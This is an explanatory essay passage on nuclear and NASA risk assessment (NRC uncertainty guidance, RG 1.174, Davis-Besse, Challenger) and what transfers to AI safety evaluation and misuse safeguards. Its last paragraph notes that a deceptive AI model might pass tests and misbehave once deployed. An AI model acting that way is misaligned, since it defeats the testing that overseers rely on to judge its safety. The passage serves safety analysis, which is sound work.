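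### How the NRC uses risk estimates today

The method is now called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it combines the resulting probabilities with "qualitative engineering judgment". Its approach to what the probabilities leave out appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), last revised in 2017. The guidance distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about a risk model:

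- Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as how often a particular pump fails.
- Model uncertainty concerns how the analysts represent the plant, such as what they assume about the way a pipe breaks.
- Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out, whether the analysts know about the omission or not.

Analysts can use a simulation to show how parameter uncertainty affects the total, and rerun it with different assumptions to explore model uncertainty. Neither step reveals much about a hazard missing from the model.

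Analysts can start by screening a known hazard. They may be able to exclude it because it can't happen at the site, such as an avalanche on a flat coast. Otherwise they can try a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, suppose at most 5,000 flights a year pass near a plant, and each has at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of hitting it. If the analysts assume that every hit would melt the core, the risk is at most 5 in 10 million a year. They may decide this is small enough to leave aircraft out of the detailed model. If it isn't, they have to study the hazard properly or change the plant. Regulators used a probabilistic study of aircraft crashes in the 1970s to keep new plants a safe distance from airports.

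Hazards that nobody has thought of can't be screened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action, among other measures, for completeness uncertainty in general, which is the uncertainty from risks missing from an analysis. As with novel attacks in the cyber template, these three measures help only if the first failure is survivable.

For sabotage, the NRC instead sets security rules that don't depend on the probability of an attack, which nobody can estimate. It defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and whether they have help from an insider. The NRC then tests the guards with mock assaults. But somebody has to decide how strong the imaginary attackers are, and a plant that passes may still lose to stronger ones.

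### Five principles for changing a plant

When a plant's owner wants to change the terms of its licence, the NRC can use the approach in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*. Under this guide, the change has to satisfy five principles:

1. The plant still meets the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster.
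3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins, the gap between the stress a component has to withstand and the stress it can withstand.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The owner monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle depends mainly on the risk model. An increase of less than 1 in a million a year in the chance of core damage counts as very small. The NRC may accept an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 a year if the plant's total chance of core damage is below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and it normally refuses larger increases. The guide has similar limits for large releases of radioactivity. A low risk estimate can't make up for losing a layer of protection, so the guide's approach resembles the separate requirements suggested for Model M, plus an estimate of the total risk.

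The second principle, defence in depth, has no number and is much harder to define. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the term for many years without always defining it consistently. The NRC's revised guide added advice on evaluating defence in depth, according to the 2018 notice that announced it, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*. In comments that the NRC published, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, warned that the new factors could be too prescriptive. It pointed out that the commissioners had decided in 2016 against formal agency-wide criteria for when defence in depth is adequate. After decades of practice, the NRC and the companies it regulates still disagreed about how precisely to define the term.

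### Davis-Besse: the principles in practice

In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prepared an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Inspectors at other US plants had found cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, coolant would escape through the hole. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for spring 2002. They agreed that the plant would shut down on 16 February 2002 and take some extra precautions until then.

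The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the decision in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). It found that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, so the staff borrowed the five principles for licence changes. The evidence looked poor on nearly all of them:

| Principle | The situation at Davis-Besse |
|---|---|
| Regulations | The licence allowed no leakage through the walls of the cooling system, and the staff suspected leaking cracks |
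| Defence in depth | Those walls are one of the main barriers between the fuel and the public |
| Safety margins | A cracked nozzle is weaker than its designers intended |
| Small increase in risk | The estimate was above the level that the NRC generally accepted |
| Monitoring | Nobody could properly inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running |

GAO concluded that the NRC had not always followed its guidance and had mostly failed to document how it applied that guidance. The risk estimate was also flawed and too low, but it still exceeded the usual limit.

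After the shutdown, workers found that acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant at that point. The analysis had concentrated on nozzles breaking and had not allowed for so much damage to the lid.

This is an example of completeness uncertainty, and a better estimate of how fast nozzles crack would not have removed it. The qualitative principles would have protected the public better, since the suspected leak was reason enough to shut the plant down without knowing what effect the leak was having. But they could only help if the NRC treated them as requirements, and it traded them off against the owner's schedule. GAO recommended specific guidance for future shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

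### The night before Challenger

NASA faced a similar choice in January 1986. The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights. The night before Challenger's launch was forecast to be unusually cold. That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time.

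NASA managers challenged the recommendation. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later told the presidential commission on the accident that someone had asked him to quantify his concerns: "I couldn't quantify it. I had no data to quantify it". He could only say that the cold was a move "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The next morning a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

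More data existed than that exchange suggests. The commission's report (1986) notes that all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The managers and engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. Counting all the flights would have given Boisjoly a number, though not a precise probability of disaster at a temperature at which no shuttle had launched.

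Reversing the burden of proof did more harm than the missing number. NASA's rules were supposed to require evidence that a launch was safe, but on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. NASA already had a qualitative warning. It had classified the booster joint as a component whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and in 1985 it had imposed a formal launch constraint because of O-ring damage. Managers then waived the constraint for each later flight.

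### NASA's numbers and its lack of them

NASA's managers did have a number for the shuttle as a whole. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

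Feynman could find no good basis for the managers' figure. About 1 in 25 solid-fuel rockets had failed, and an official responsible for launch safety thought that great care might improve this to 1 in 100. NASA replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success had to be close to 1. Feynman noted that it was unclear whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'.

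He also criticized NASA's claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius, and NASA reasoned that the ring could have lost three times as much before it failed. But the designers had never intended the rings to erode at all, so NASA was treating a sign that something was wrong as evidence of safety.

NASA largely avoided probabilistic analysis before the Challenger accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits NASA and the Department of Defense with developing the methods that Rasmussen's team used, yet NASA made little use of them for the shuttle. NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* (2011) says that an early calculation for the Apollo moon programme gave an unacceptably low chance of success, which discouraged further quantitative work until after Challenger. NASA relied instead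 on lists of how each component might fail and how serious the result would be. These lists were useful, but they had hundreds of entries in the most serious category and no probabilities to show which ones deserved attention first.

After the accident, a National Research Council committee criticized this approach in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) and urged NASA to use probabilistic methods. A proper analysis would have shown that the 1 in 100,000 figure was wishful thinking, because someone would have had to derive it from the record of real rockets. The case is therefore evidence against relying on unsupported numbers and against demanding a number before listening to a warning, but it also supports doing the calculation when the data exist.

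### How much of this transfers to AI?

Nuclear engineers had advantages that AI developers lack. By 1978 they had hundreds of reactor-years of experience with large commercial plants, and their designs changed slowly. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100, but still warned against extending them more than about five years ahead. An AI developer may replace its best model within months. The new model may have abilities the old one lacked, so any failure rate from the old model's use would be a weak guide to the new one.

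The NRC could also order a plant to shut down, and Congress could press the NRC to have its own study reviewed. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports depended on an agreement with the company. AI developers are closer in this respect to NASA, which built the shuttle, judged its safety and decided when to launch. A regulator doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running, but GAO could later reconstruct what had happened and publish its findings.

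The comparison with AI is closest for deliberate attacks. Rasmussen's team could not estimate how often people would try to sabotage a plant, just as AI developers can't estimate how many people will try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. A developer could copy the design basis threat by describing the skills and budget of the attackers its safeguards must defeat, and how long those attackers keep trying. It could then test the safeguards against people who match the description. The requirement for large-scale misuse in the Model M example, 1,000 hours of paid attacks, is a simple version of this.

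Still, the nuclear case is easier in two ways. Saboteurs usually have to reach a plant and may get only one attempt, whereas people who misuse a model can try thousands of times from anywhere. The damage from sabotage also had a rough limit, although its probability was unknown. Lewis and colleagues mention analyses which concluded that the worst sabotage should do no more harm than the worst accident, and the study had already calculated the harm from the worst accident. AI developers have no similar calculation that could serve as a limit on the harm from the worst misuse.

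Deception by an AI model has no good counterpart in a reactor, though shared flaws do. Lewis and colleagues describe a German reactor in which all the new relays in the shutdown circuit had the same defect, because their plastic coating had not cured properly. Copies of an AI model can also share a flaw, so a developer can learn from how nuclear engineers handle failures with a common cause. At the Monticello plant in the US, testers found a similar problem before the reactor began operating and had it corrected. They could rely on that test because a relay works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a deceptive model might work properly in tests and misbehave once it was in use.
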